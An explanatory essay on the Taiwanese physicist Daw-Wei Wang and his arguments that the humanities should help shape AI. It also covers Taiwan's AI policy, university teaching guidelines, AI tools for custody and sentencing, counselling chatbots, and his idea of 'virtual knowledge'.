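# Daw-Wei Wang on AI ethics and the place of the humanities in the age of AI

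## Who Daw-Wei Wang is and the debate he writes in

Daw-Wei Wang (王道維) is a theoretical physicist at National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu, Taiwan. He writes, mostly in Chinese, about how generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text, images or other content on request) affects knowledge, education and human judgment. He argues that the humanities and social sciences should help shape AI and how people use it. He publishes much of this writing on his personal blog, which he lists on his university page as the place for his non-research articles.

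Wang began his career as a physicist. His physics department page at National Tsing Hua University, *王道維 教授*, lists a first degree in physics from Tsing Hua in 1995, a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2000, and four years of postdoctoral research, two at Maryland and two at Harvard. He joined the Tsing Hua faculty in 2005 and became a full professor in 2010. His field was condensed matter theory, particularly how large numbers of strongly interacting particles behave together in semiconductors or in gases of extremely cold atoms and molecules. Most of his published papers are in this field.

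From 2018 he put more of his time into AI, first for the natural sciences and then for more distant fields such as law and psychology. With colleagues, he used machine learning to work out the core structure of collapsing stars from gravitational waves, to find young stars in astronomical data, and to tell apart the parts of a nerve cell that receive signals and the parts that send them. National Tsing Hua University's *王道維*, a second profile on the general education centre's site, lists a US patent application, since approved, for a way of training a decision-making model on ordinary written language. His team also built an AI assistant for family mediation that predicts custody decisions. According to the university, courts have introduced it in mediation, and it won a gold prize in a 2024 AI competition.

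Since 2016 Wang has also headed the university's counselling centre, an unusual job for a physicist. The two sides of his work seem to have met partly by accident. In June 2026 the psychiatry department of Taiwan's Tri-Service General Hospital invited him to speak, and he assumed his psychology projects would have little to do with what psychiatrists need. Wang (2026), in *AI科技於心理與精神醫學的應用(三總精神醫學部演講投影片)*, recalls that he changed his mind while preparing the slides in conversation with the chatbot Claude, and that the doctors he met afterwards agreed with him. He concluded that AI now connects fields through the human values and ways of communicating that their practical work has in common, and no longer only through shared theory.

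### The centre for AI in the humanities and social sciences

The post that matters most for this subject is his deputy directorship of the university's Center for Application and Development of AI in Humanity and Social Science. His physics page gives its start date as September 2021, but his general education page gives September 2016. The earlier date can't be right, because the centre did not exist yet. National Tsing Hua University's *110學年度第 1 學期第 1 次研究發展會議紀錄* (2021), the minutes of a research committee, records that on 5 August 2021, when there was only a preparatory office, the committee approved the proposal to set up the centre. The general education page also gives September 2016 for the counselling post, one line higher, so someone probably copied that date by mistake.

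Wen-yuan Lin, a sociologist of science and technology, proposed the centre and still directs it. He told the committee that interests in technology and capital drive most AI development, and that only a few organisations in Taiwan worked on AI from the perspective of the humanities and social sciences. Scholars in those fields who wanted to take part, he argued, faced a high technical barrier alone. The centre would therefore provide what no single historian or sociologist could build, such as a system for labelling texts, an inventory of databases, and contacts with engineers. Seventeen researchers from seven of the university's colleges had signed up by the time of the proposal. The centre was to have three groups, for databases, research, and what Lin calls public AI, meaning AI that serves public values and that people outside the technology companies help make.

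So far, the centre has produced the labelling system, programs that collect court rulings and statutes for legal research, a ten-episode online introduction to AI for people in the humanities, and a tool, still in testing, that flags online posts suggesting a risk of suicide for mental health professionals to review. It has also consulted historians and communication scholars about ethical guidelines. The meetings where the disciplines would try to reach a consensus on those guidelines were still being planned at the time of the university's progress report, which suggests that work on the tools has moved faster than work on the ethics.

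In May 2026 Wang was one of two speakers at a public lecture Lin hosted on collaboration between these fields and AI. The announcement, National Tsing Hua University's *2026 Collaborative Innovation between the Humanities, Social Sciences, and AI* (2026), describes the humanities and social sciences as "essential partners in innovation" that no longer only look back on what others have made. The wording is the organisers', but it is close to the position Wang defends.

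### Language models, hallucinations and prompts

Most of Wang's arguments concern large language models, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model on large amounts of text until it can continue a text plausibly. Given some words, the model calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. It answers a question in the same way, because an answer is a plausible continuation of the question. Developers then train the model further to make its answers more useful and more often true, and many chatbots can also search the web.

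The basic procedure does not guarantee truth, so a plausible continuation can be false. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. National Tsing Hua University's *NTHU Integrates Generative AI Teaching into the Humanities and Social Sciences* (2024) gives an example from Cho-Ying Li, a historian and the dean of humanities and social sciences. Li found that ChatGPT could divide unpunctuated classical Chinese into sentences with up to 90% accuracy, better than a beginner. When he asked it where to look for historical materials, it sometimes recommended articles that do not exist. Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, but good answers and invented ones are still worded with equal confidence, and telling them apart in a case like Li's takes some knowledge of history. Wang has his own term, virtual knowledge, for usable text that is not guaranteed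 to be correct.

A prompt is what the user types to get an answer, and its wording affects that answer. Lin compares prompts to spells. In September 2023 his centre released a collection of them for humanities courses, and National Tsing Hua University's *開學了 清華大學 AI 虛擬助教上線* (2023) quotes one. The student pastes in several articles, labels them, and asks the model who belongs to the network around accessible facilities that the author describes and how those people are related. The student also asks it to list the key points from the original text. Compared with "summarise this", the prompt directs the model to particular documents and requires the student to decide first what is worth asking. Other prompts in the collection tell the model to question the student as Socrates would. Developers can also write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions for every conversation. Little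 TAI, the physics teaching assistant that Wang's group built on ChatGPT, has one, which is why it steered a student back to physics when the student asked about its Instagram account.

### AI policy in Taiwan

Taiwan's government took up AI policy early and focused first on industry. *Transdisciplinary AI Exploration in the Humanities and Social Sciences*, Mishra's review of a Taiwanese book with the same title, dates the start of this policy to 2017, when the science ministry launched a five-year strategy with NT$16 billion for research centres and training. A broader action plan for 2018 to 2021 followed. Eye on Taiwan's *Taiwan Cabinet approves plan to spur AI industry development* put the plan's budget at NT$36 billion when the cabinet approved it, while later accounts give NT$40 billion.

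The training targets are less clear because they differ between sources. *Cabinet plans to develop the nation's AI industry*, on the government's AI Taiwan site, gives a target of 1,000 advanced researchers and 5,000 AI professionals by 2021. *Premier vows to turn Taiwan into AI technology leader*, from PDIS, a government office for digital innovation, gives the same target for researchers but adds 20,000 engineers to apply AI. By 2023, AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan* put the number of people trained under the plan at 33,000. These figures probably use different definitions of an AI worker.

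The targets have kept growing. In 2024 the premier proposed training 200,000 people in AI skills within eight years, as Taiwan Today reported. President Lai Ching-te has since set a goal of 500,000 AI professionals by 2040, backed by a government venture fund of NT$100 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan aims to train 500,000 AI professionals*.

These policies do address social questions, mostly from 2023 on. The second action plan, for 2023 to 2026, aims to raise the value of the AI industry above NT$250 billion, but it also provides for studies of how AI changes society and jobs, and for a centre to evaluate AI systems. The draft of a basic law on AI that the science council published in July 2024 listed seven principles, including human autonomy, fairness and accountability. Still, economic aims fairly clearly outweigh social ones. In an interview about AI and democracy, Bo-Jiun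 Jing suggested, in the form of a question, that public discussion in Taiwan focuses on high-tech opportunity and geopolitical importance, perhaps more than on risk, regulation or disruption. The budgets give some support to that view.

The book that Mishra reviewed is an attempt to correct that balance. Chien-Liang Lee, a constitutional lawyer at the research institute Academia Sinica, edited it with Wen-yuan Lin, the founder of the Tsing Hua centre, and the university's press published it in 2022. Its seventeen essays are by lawyers, political scientists, sociologists, psychologists, designers and computer engineers. Several raise points that an engineer might miss. An essay on systems that give judges information about sentencing traces how lawyers' common sense can end up fixed in software. Another argues that the right liability rules for medical AI depend on whether a society mainly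 wants to avoid risk or to encourage innovation, a choice that technical work cannot settle. Others deal with predictive policing, deepfakes, and whether opinion surveys can decide what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone.

The editors hoped that the values of these disciplines would enter AI early, in its design, regulation and evaluation. Mishra thinks the book largely succeeds, but that its contributors seldom respond to one another and a handful of chapters only describe existing debates. The first criticism is more serious, because the whole point of the project is that disciplines should work together.

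### Tsing Hua's response to ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, National Tsing Hua University set up a working group in February 2023, with members from every college and two students, and published teaching guidelines on 1 May. Its press release, *清華大學公布教學指引 明訂將培養學生 AI 素養*, calls it the first university in Taiwan to commit explicitly to teaching AI literacy, meaning knowing what AI systems can and cannot do and how to use them without giving up one's own judgment. The university's president, W. John Kao, said that it was naive to think one could hide from the change under some rock, and that rote memorisation had lost its point.

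Wang and Lin are both listed as contributors to the text, whose English version is titled National Tsing Hua University's *Guidelines for Collaboration, Co-learning, and Cultivation of Artificial Intelligence Competencies*. GPT-4 translated it, and two staff members proofread the translation. The guidelines rest on two principles, transparency and responsibility. Transparency means that teachers state their rules on AI and everyone discloses how they have used it. Responsibility means that users treat AI as one source among several, check its output, and answer for whatever they hand in. The guidelines also warn about bias, plagiarism and the opacity of language models, and advise teachers to try their take-home exam questions on an AI first and reconsider the ones it answers well.

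The guidelines leave most decisions to the individual teacher. National Tsing Hua University's *將生成式 AI 的倫理聲明納入教學大綱* (2023), a companion document on course outlines, lets teachers allow AI freely, allow it on condition that students explain how they used it, forbid it and say how the ban will work, or declare the matter irrelevant to the course. This tolerance also means that the guidelines by themselves change little. Wang (2023) made a similar point in the conference slides *從物理課的虛擬助教到人社領域的指令工程*, arguing that guidance from above is not enough to bring AI into teaching, and that teachers have to judge where their own students most need it and design the uses themselves. In the courses he described, students could use AI for everything except exams.

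By early 2024, National Tsing Hua University (NTHU) had added five courses that combine generative AI with subjects such as history, law and social analysis. Since then, the concern has shifted from whether to allow AI to whether students still learn. In its later *NTHU Implementation Guidelines on AI Ethics Statements and Learning Assessment*, the university asks teachers to decide which abilities students must show on their own, and divides assessment into a controlled and an uncontrolled track.

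Other Taiwanese universities have taken up the same theme. National Chengchi University has a centre that combines AI with its strengths in the humanities and social sciences. Chung Yuan Christian University requires all first-year students to take two introductory AI courses. It links these courses to humanistic literacy, the ability to interpret, weigh values and judge in context that the humanities and social sciences train. A national programme due to start in February 2027 will fund courses that combine these fields with data analysis and AI. One of the two reasons given in its prospectus, *「人文智慧 AI 人才淬鍊計畫」計畫推動內容說明*, is that humanities students need help turning their abilities into concrete results and social value. This argument presents AI as a help to the humanities, whereas Wang is more interested in what the humanities can contribute to AI.

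Some people in this debate put technical training first, and the national plans, with their ever larger counts of AI professionals, tend toward that view. Wang holds that the humanities and social sciences must help shape AI and its use, alongside engineers. Others would restrict AI in teaching. They can cite National Taiwan University's *Guideline for Generative AI Use in Courses* (2026), which warns that students who rely heavily on AI answers learn less and think less critically, though the guideline itself is moderate and sorts AI use into three levels. Still others would rebuild universities around AI. That ambition is present at least in the name of the "AI University" initiative, which the chip company NVIDIA is pursuing with four Taiwanese universities, including Tsing Hua, according to 張 in *NVIDIA-NYCU Innovation Center*.

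## Why Wang wants the humanities and social sciences to help shape AI

Wang's argument starts from a difference between fields. His group released an AI assistant for physics in 2023 and needed almost three more years to produce one for the humanities and social sciences. Explaining in July 2026 why the second was harder, Wang wrote that most questions in science and engineering have a "standard answer", backed by mathematics or experimental data and nearly the same in every region and culture. A physics assistant therefore has the fairly clear task of helping students understand or derive the answer. In the humanities and social sciences, students learn mainly by thinking their way through a question, and even a known answer can look different from another angle. He thinks students can hardly do this thinking apart from their own culture, social setting and experience.

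A student in Wang's physics course asked Little TAI why the third term of an expression was 5x². The program apologised for a mistake, recalculated and got 5x² again, which had been right all along. Wang included the student's feedback in his 2023 conference slides, which was that such apologies made it slow to tell when the program was really wrong. The student could check the answer with algebra, but no calculation of that kind decides whether a history of a rebellion is fair to the rebels, or which of two loving parents should bring up a child.

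The line between the fields is less clear than this. Historians can establish whether a document exists, and physicists still argue about what quantum mechanics means. But Wang's argument requires only the weaker claim that in some fields, many important questions stay open after everyone agrees on the facts. In his slides, Wang says these fields need several perspectives and an analysis of the values behind an answer.

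Wang notes in the same slides that machine learning optimises a task from beginning to end, whereas education is about the person, not the task. He calls the two almost contradictory. If a program writes a student's essay, the task is done but the student has learned nothing. Something similar can happen in a court or a clinic. Engineers can measure how often a program's output matches the answer they want, but an accuracy score can't determine what outcome would be good for the person concerned. Somebody has to decide that first, and lawyers, historians, psychologists and philosophers can help.

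After the psychiatry lecture in June 2026, Wang said that AI links fields through the human values and ways of communicating in their practical work. He was talking more about what doctors and counsellors do than about their theories. If he is right, the people who should help shape a system also include those who know how to question a frightened teenager or calm two angry parents, whether or not they have studied philosophy.

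### Courts

The family mediation assistant that Wang's team built predicts which parent a court would give custody to. Parents who can foresee the ruling have a reason to settle. Two other Taiwanese researchers, the law professor Sieh-chuen Huang and the East Asian studies scholar Hsuan-lei Shao, have published studies showing how such predictions can work.

Huang and Shao (2019), in *人工智慧與法律資料分析之方法與應用*, used 448 district court custody rulings from 2012 to 2014, covering 690 children. In every case both parents were Taiwanese, both wanted custody, and the court gave it to one of them. They described each case by the factors judges must consider under the Civil Code, then trained a model by gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model's prediction matched the court's decision in 95.7% of cases. Who had been the main carer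 mattered most (0.356), followed by the child's wishes (0.267) and how parent and child got on (0.152).

In a second study, *以人工智慧讀取親權酌定裁判文本*, Huang and Shao did without the legal experts who had chosen and coded the factors, and instead gave a neural network passages from the rulings. Accuracy fell to about 77%. Some of that drop probably reflects the value of legal expertise, but the two studies also used different methods, and today's language models are far better at processing text than that network was. Both studies also relied on rulings that judges wrote after making up their minds, and a couple in mediation has no such tidy account of its case.

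Accuracy here means agreement with past judges. If those judges were unfair to some group of parents, an accurate model will be unfair to them too. In *新住民相關親權酌定裁判書的文字探勘*, Shao and Huang looked for such unfairness in 116 custody rulings, 31 of which involved a parent from abroad. They plotted each ruling by its vocabulary. The rulings with and without a foreign parent overlapped, so the researchers could not conclude directly that the courts treated foreign-born parents unequally. However, a closer analysis found that words about leaving the country and living conditions carried more weight when one parent was foreign.

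A judge may have good reason to ask whether a child will be taken abroad, but routinely asking every foreign mother treats them all as suspects. The calculation showed the difference, but deciding whether it was bias required a view about equality. This is a very clear example of Wang's distinction, although it comes from other people's work.

Wang's own views on biased rulings are clearer in criminal law. In 2010, a lenient sentence for the sexual assault of a young child led to street protests in Taipei, and the Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, began building databases that show judges how their colleagues have sentenced similar cases. In *使用統計分析與機器學習推動法事實研究*, Meng-chi Lien, Judy Lin and Wang (2026) argue that this official system rests on legal misunderstandings. It covers only district court rulings, yet the High Court overturns about 40% of those that reach it on appeal. It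 also sorts cases by facts that may not have affected the sentence. For drunk driving, it lists the type of vehicle and the place where police stopped the driver, and judges have asked what these have to do with guilt. For guns, the menu did not include modified weapons, which account for most cases of the most common gun offence.

The three authors worked from the law instead. Judges must give their reasons for a sentence in the ruling, so people labelled those reasons in 1,341 final judgments on gun offences from 2018 to 2020, and a model learned to predict the sentence from the labels. Its average error was 4.42 months. Part of that accuracy probably comes from sentences clustering at or below the legal minimum, since a guess near the minimum will seldom be far off. Turning oneself in, showing remorse or having pitiable circumstances made a large difference to the sentence, while previous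 convictions were common but made little difference.

This study supports Wang's position better than any general statement of it. A legal scholar changed which rulings went into the data and what the model counted as a cause, and no amount of tuning would have made up for the wrong choice. The authors discuss bias only briefly. They say that studying the facts of each crime might still uncover influences that judges never write down, such as a bias toward harsher sentences for one race or region, and that any reform would have to examine these. Their method would tend to miss such influences because it relies on the reasons judges give.

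In July 2026, Wang's group opened a database of about four million district court rulings, half a million of them in family cases. Wang (2026), in *為量化法實證研究添加一個工具*, says that the database offers "description", not evaluation. In his view, the developers only make the data easier to see, and it is entirely for legal researchers and practitioners to judge whether a pattern is reasonable and what it means in law. This may be too modest a view of the developers' role, because the sentencing study shows that a descriptive system can mislead through the categories on its menu. The people who choose those categories share some of the responsibility for what judges see.

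Courts elsewhere have given AI much more to do while keeping the judge responsible. In Shenzhen, China, an AI system has assisted with more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, but only a judge can bear judicial responsibility, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). That rule settles whom to blame, but it can't guarantee that a judge with a full docket has thought about the draft on the screen. Newtalk's *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範* (2026) reports that Taiwan's justice ministry and Judicial Yuan are now promoting language models and guidelines of their own, while prosecutors occasionally receive complaints that show signs of AI use and cite the wrong articles of law.

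Taiwanese legal scholars have gone further than Wang in working out which of these problems are technical. In *人工智慧時代的司法韌性*, Kai-ping Su (2026) distinguishes two kinds of response. When deepfakes make digital evidence unreliable, courts need better ways to authenticate it, but their values do not change. AI that helps set sentences, in his view, may conflict with due process, equality and the principle that punishment should fit the crime. Courts would then be redefining constitutional values, not just adjusting their tools. Engineers can use this distinction to judge when they can proceed on their own.

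A technically successful explanation can also fail the person it concerns. Huang argues in *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐* that methods for exposing a model's inner workings may produce explanations too complicated to mean much to the people affected. She would rather tell them how the system decided for others like them, what data it was trained on, which factors counted most and how well it performs.

### Counselling and psychiatry

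Wang's group designs its psychology tools to leave some of the work to people. One of them, 小慢‧覺察 (roughly, Xiaoman Awareness), chats with a user for twenty or thirty exchanges and then writes a report on five personality traits and six areas of life. Wang (2026) calls it a mirror in *心理測驗AI助理--小慢‧覺察*. It gives no diagnosis and does not replace counselling. He writes that what to do after seeing oneself is a matter between people and needs real expertise and company.

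This leads to some good design choices in Xiaoman. Many personality tests produce a full set of results however carelessly a person answers, and the results are vague enough for anyone to recognise themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Xiaoman's reports show "no data" for any area the user did not talk about, and they quote the user's words so that the user can dispute the findings.

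Still, scoring someone for conscientiousness goes beyond what a mirror does. In the sample conversation that Wang published with the tool, a test user describes feeling guilty about her tired mother while she enjoys university. Xiaoman replies that this is normal and shows she is a responsible person. The reply is kind and quite possibly true, but it is an interpretation, so the comparison fails by the post's own standard that a mirror which adds things is no longer a mirror.

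Privacy raises a harder problem. Users need no account, the system deletes conversations after 24 hours, and nobody on the team knows who the users are, so nobody can come to their aid. Xiaoman cannot contact anyone, so Wang gives the numbers of two 24-hour helplines and advises minors to use the tool only with a teacher's or elder's knowledge. Yet one part of the report covers "signals worth noting", so the program may well detect a sign of danger that no professional ever sees. A version that alerted someone would protect some users but make others afraid to confide in it. Better engineering could make the alerts more accurate, but somebody would still have to weigh the risk of missing users in danger against the risk of losing users' trust.

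The tools for professionals follow a similar division. Wang (2026), in *AI科技於青少年心理健康領域的應用 (Part III)*, presents a program for young counsellors that asks about a client and then maps the case according to three schools of therapy: cognitive-behavioural, humanistic, and one centred on emotional relationships. The maps separate what the evidence supports from what is still a guess. Wang calls the program a discussion partner. It does not supervise the counsellor or decide the diagnosis or the direction of treatment. The interpretive character of the field has visibly shaped the software, which offers three readings of the case where an engineer might have looked for the most probable one.

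A companion program lets trainees practise on six simulated teenagers, who open up when the trainee shows understanding and withdraw when advice comes too soon. Commercial chatbots often drop the role when self-harm comes up, so the group trained its own model further on about 600,000 posts from the mood board of Dcard, a Taiwanese social site. The model learned how young people in Taiwan write about being unhappy. After each conversation, the program also comments on it turn by turn as an "AI supervisor". This seems inconsistent with the other program, which is not supposed to act as a supervisor, although correcting an exercise is less serious than supervising a real case.

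Wang says that trainees can practise there without ethical worries, and it is true that no real patient can be harmed. But the 600,000 posts came from real people, many of them presumably in distress, and one can ask whether they would have agreed to this use. Xiaoman's users, by contrast, are promised that their conversations will never be used as a dataset.

### The case against him

The best reason for doubting Wang is that human judgment has its own faults. Zoe McCallum argued in November 2026 that she would rather have an AI for a judge. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises her case and extends it to every kind of evaluation, including marks and careers. An AI can draw on the whole of the law, its judgment does not depend on the time of day, and even a slight test will show that people are more biased. Engineers can also run a model on thousands of invented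 cases, change only the nationality of a parent, and measure what happens, which nobody can do with a judge. Once they find a bias, they can reduce it for every future case at once.

Downes, who writes about education and technology, accepts most of this but thinks it leaves something out. He argues that people sense countless small differences between cases without being able to name them, and that AI systems are "still toys" compared with the human brain. This reply is weak because prejudice, to the person who holds it, can also feel like an impression they can't name or explain.

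Wang could draw a better answer from his own sentencing study. If a model can predict gun sentences to within a few months on average, judges were already fairly consistent in those cases, so inconsistency was not the courts' main problem. The open question was whether sentences near the minimum were right, and a model trained on them will only repeat them. Removing bias also requires a choice. Engineers can make a custody model equally accurate for Taiwanese and foreign-born parents, or make it recommend custody equally often for both groups, but they may be unable to do both when the groups' circumstances differ.

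This argument shows that somebody has to choose, but not that the choice belongs to humanities scholars. Legislators and constitutional courts have a better claim to decide what equality requires, and engineers can read moral philosophy as well as anyone. Nor does a human always have to make the final decision. Wen-tsong Chiou (2025), in *智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰*, argues that a system that has learned to imitate legal reasoning could, under certain conditions, make fully automatic decisions without violating the rule of law. On this view, a system's purpose matters more than whether a person is involved. Chiou worries mainly about systems that search for hidden correlations, because they keep giving officials new reasons to intervene in people's lives, beyond what existing legal principles can control.

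Kao, Tsing Hua's president, has offered some support for Wang's position. He told Jung (2026), in *'AI is not God'*, that if the data are biased or incomplete, the answer will be incomplete too. He also said that people in many countries fear relying on systems trained largely on English and Chinese text, and that no single department can deal with AI. Wang had made a stronger claim in 2023, that generative AI had no training data on Traditional Chinese or regional knowledge. That was an exaggeration, since his colleague Li found that ChatGPT could punctuate classical Chinese well, and Kao's narrower claim is safer. An engineer can fill a gap in the data, usually more cheaply than a historian could, but someone has to notice the gap first, and people who know the missing material are more likely to do so.

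Power is another issue, because a handful of companies train the leading models and a sociologist in Hsinchu has no say in how they do it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, thinks this view is out of date. In a public conversation recorded in SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Tang said that engineers and rule-makers used to decide things in advance and everyone else had to live with the result, but that now a person who dislikes a tool can ask an AI agent to build a better one overnight.

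Wang's group is a fair example. Lin, the doctoral candidate who built the database of rulings, had already made several small tools for lawyers with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software. Such tools could close a gap Wang has described between legal scholars, who tend to lack the skills to handle large amounts of data, and computer scientists, who often care only about improving the algorithm. He suggests that the field may need a lower threshold for taking part rather than more advanced technology. Tang's point has a limit, however, because someone who builds an application on a commercial model can change its instructions and menus, but most of the model's behavior comes from training done elsewhere.

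## What Wang means by virtual knowledge, and what is left for human judgment

In his 2023 conference slides, Wang defines virtual knowledge (虛擬知識) as text from a large language model that a person can consult and use after asking a question and supplying suitable assumptions to make sense of the answer. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot relies on a model that somebody else trained, and has to decide how far to trust its answers.

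The clause about assumptions is the most interesting part of the definition. An encyclopaedia writer has to spell out assumptions for general readers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe or a contract is valid makes many assumptions without noticing, such as whether "safe" means raw or cooked, or which country's law applies. Two people can therefore take different claims from the same sentence, and one of them may be mistaken even though the text has no error.

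National Taiwan Normal University, which organised Wang's lecture of 8 July 2026, reports in *臺師大「AI時代的人才培育」線上講座 開啟學習的新視野* (2026) that he placed virtual knowledge between opinion and knowledge. Plato's dialogue *Meno* had already put true opinion in that gap. In it, Socrates points out that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there just as well as a guide who knows the way. He adds that true opinions run away unless somebody ties them down by working out the reason. Virtual knowledge has the further weakness that it may be false, but it too can be useful before anyone has worked out the reason.

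### Reliable answers, creative ideas and convenience

Wang divides the educational uses of generative AI by whether people want reliable answers, creative ideas or convenience. In his blog post *「AI虛擬知識」才是核心問題,需要改變既有的教育理念* (2024), he calls creative ideas and convenience almost entirely beneficial, because they spare teachers and students a lot of mechanical work. He sees the real difficulty in reliable answers. AI cannot guarantee the most correct and suitable content, which is why he calls its knowledge "virtual".

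Wang has good reason to single out reliable answers. A teacher who asks for ten titles for a talk can discard nine bad ones without harm, but a student who asks for the boiling point of a solvent usually doesn't know it, so she would have trouble noticing a wrong figure.

The division is less clear in practice. The link with psychiatry that Wang found with Claude's help began as a creative idea in his sense. Once he meant to tell doctors about it, it became a claim that could be false, and he needed their agreement to confirm it. Most creative ideas probably become claims of this kind if anyone acts on them.

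AI's convenience does a different kind of harm, as Wang's own later writing makes clear. In July 2026, he wrote that letting a tool like NotebookLM, which is Google's tool for summarising documents and answering questions about them, read a book for a student looks convenient for writing reports but may be a disaster for learning, because the student has not read anything. This is true even if the summary is perfectly accurate. His 2023 slides had already warned that AI's convenience would make passive learners lazier, and that they would end up mediocre and replaceable. So the 2024 claim that only reliable answers pose a real problem for learning is too narrow even by his own standards. Better models will help with the problem of truth, but not with the problem of what people stop doing for themselves.

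### The post-knowledge age

Wang argued in the July lecture that because AI produces virtual knowledge in bulk, traditional human knowledge is suffering from inflation and society has already entered a post-knowledge age (後知識時代). In his view, having knowledge is less of an advantage than it was, so the difference in rank between teachers and learners shrinks and universities have to rethink how they train people. He had introduced the phrase by 2023 in an essay for Storm Media, a Taiwanese news outlet. The essay's title means roughly "Welcoming the arrival of the post-knowledge age".

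Others report the same loss of value. In the opinion piece *面對AI新時代，教育工作者、主管應有的健康態度*, Chen (陳家聲, 2026), a management scholar at National Taiwan University, writes that knowledge has lost much of its value and that schools that only pass it on will eventually disappear. He quotes Bryan Bischof, who teaches data science at Rutgers University, as admitting that he no longer has any idea what to teach. Bischof rewrites his materials every term and may find them out of date a week or two later. This is also depreciation, but it comes from the speed at which new tools appear rather than from a flood of text.

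The comparison with inflation has a flaw. Money loses value when there is more of it because banknotes are interchangeable, but statements aren't. A thousand plausible estimates of how much weight a bridge can carry do not make an engineer's tested estimate less valuable, and they may make it more valuable because it is harder to find. *Navigating the New Landscape of Knowledge in the Age of Generative AI* makes the related argument that AI has no filter comparable to that of scholarly journals, which reject much of what they receive. Text that looks like knowledge has become easy to produce, and checking has become relatively more valuable, except where software can do it.

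Abundance is also less visible to the person asking. Charles Sturt University's *Generative AI could usher in an age of public ignorance* (2025), a summary of press coverage of a study, contrasts AI with the internet. The internet exposed people to more sources, while AI answers a query with a single response that seems authoritative but leaves out the context. Shoppers notice inflation because prices rise everywhere, but someone who gets one confident answer has no comparable sign that the same model would have given a different one to a slightly different question.

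The name of the new age seems exaggerated in a longer view. In *Knowledge in an Age of Black Boxes*, Larry Sanger (2026), a co-founder of Wikipedia, treats both Wikipedia and AI as recent epistemic institutions, meaning social arrangements through which people get what they take to be knowledge. He holds that each has its own risks, benefits and best methods of use. Like AI, Wikipedia gave everyone free text with no guarantee of accuracy, and people learned, with mixed success, when to rely on it, without needing to conclude that knowledge was over.

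Whether people keep their rank depends on what it was based on. A teacher who ranked above her students because she knew facts they didn't has lost much of that advantage. Another Taiwanese opinion piece, *點擊可得知識，卻得不到教師的溫度* (蔡鎤銘 Tsai, 2026), accepts that teachers no longer have a monopoly on knowledge but denies that this makes them worth less. Tsai argues that they still select and reorganise material for particular students, and show them how to ask, verify and look at a question from several sides. He also cites the weaknesses of current AI, such as trouble with complicated social situations, but AI may overcome these. His point about selecting and verifying is stronger, because a beginner might not have suspected the articles that ChatGPT invented for the historian Li.

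Wang's slides suggest that a new ranking of students may replace the old one. He sorts students by how well they learn a subject in the traditional way and by how well they use AI. He thinks those who are weak in the subject but good with AI gain the most from his physics course, and that a future in which everyone uses AI would select for skill with it. AI would then narrow the gap for some students and put others at a new disadvantage.

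### Masters and slaves of knowledge

In the July lecture, Wang warned that students who rely on AI for marks or an easy pass, and lose the will to learn, become "slaves of knowledge". He described a "master of knowledge" as someone who has an independent motive for learning and decides its direction. He thinks education should at least ensure that AI neither defines nor replaces the student.

The distinction is about motivation, so it is more useful against laziness than against error. An amateur with a mistaken theory of gravity may be extremely motivated, spend every evening with a chatbot and direct the whole enquiry himself. In his 2024 post, Wang compared students learning from virtual knowledge to a neural network learning from data, and admitted that this might suit only students who like to learn actively and might even turn out badly. The comparison leaves out an important part of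 training, in which a program repeatedly measures the network's error and adjusts the network accordingly. The amateur gets no such measurement unless he knows how to look for one.

Dependence also doesn't always amount to slavery. A physicist who trusts a doctor about her blood pressure is still in charge of her life, and everyone depends on others for most of what they believe. Being able to tell when trust is reasonable matters more than avoiding dependence.

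### Two questions for a chatbot

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how far a car travels before it stops if it is moving at 20 metres per second and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second. The chatbot squares the speed, divides by twice the deceleration and gets 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres. The student can check this without trusting the formula. The car takes 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds to stop and its average speed is 10 metres per second, so it travels 4 × 10 = 40 metres.

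But perhaps the student wanted to know whether a driver would hit a child standing 50 metres ahead. A driver who takes one second to react travels another 20 metres before braking, so the car needs 60 metres to stop. The answer of 40 metres was the correct braking distance, but the student had mistaken it for the total stopping distance. Even mechanics requires some judgment before and after the calculation.

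If the student asks what caused the First World War, the chatbot might list alliances, an arms race, imperial rivalry, nationalism and the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Some of this is easy to check. The assassination took place on 28 June 1914, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later. But the student can't work out from dates how much weight each cause deserves, and historians who know the chronology still disagree about it. The German historian Fritz Fischer caused an uproar in the 1960s by stressing Germany's ambitions, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments.

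The student has to decide what "cause" means here. It could be the event that set off the war, the conditions that turned a regional quarrel into a European one, or the decisions someone deserves blame for. A list of five causes looks balanced partly because it avoids this choice. The student can use a good current model to get an explanation of the dispute between historians, possibly a better one than many textbooks give, or an argument for one side. This provides better material for a judgment, but the student still needs to see why one argument is stronger than another.

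### Does virtual knowledge disappear when models stop making mistakes?

Wang chose the term "virtual knowledge" when chatbots made mistakes that a first-year student could catch. Today's models make far fewer, and Kvarkadabra's *Plato in the Machine* describes the best models' answers as almost always correct.

Even so, a count of correct answers doesn't show how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses wrongly on the other 20 and the second responds "I don't know" to each, only the first gives false answers. That difference matters a lot to users. So the problem Wang describes depends partly on how developers train a model to respond to such questions.

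If such errors are what make virtual knowledge "virtual", the category will shrink as models improve. Wang suggests that they are by referring to a missing guarantee, but this explanation can't be quite right as it stands, because textbooks and professors offer no guarantee either and nobody calls the physics they teach virtual.

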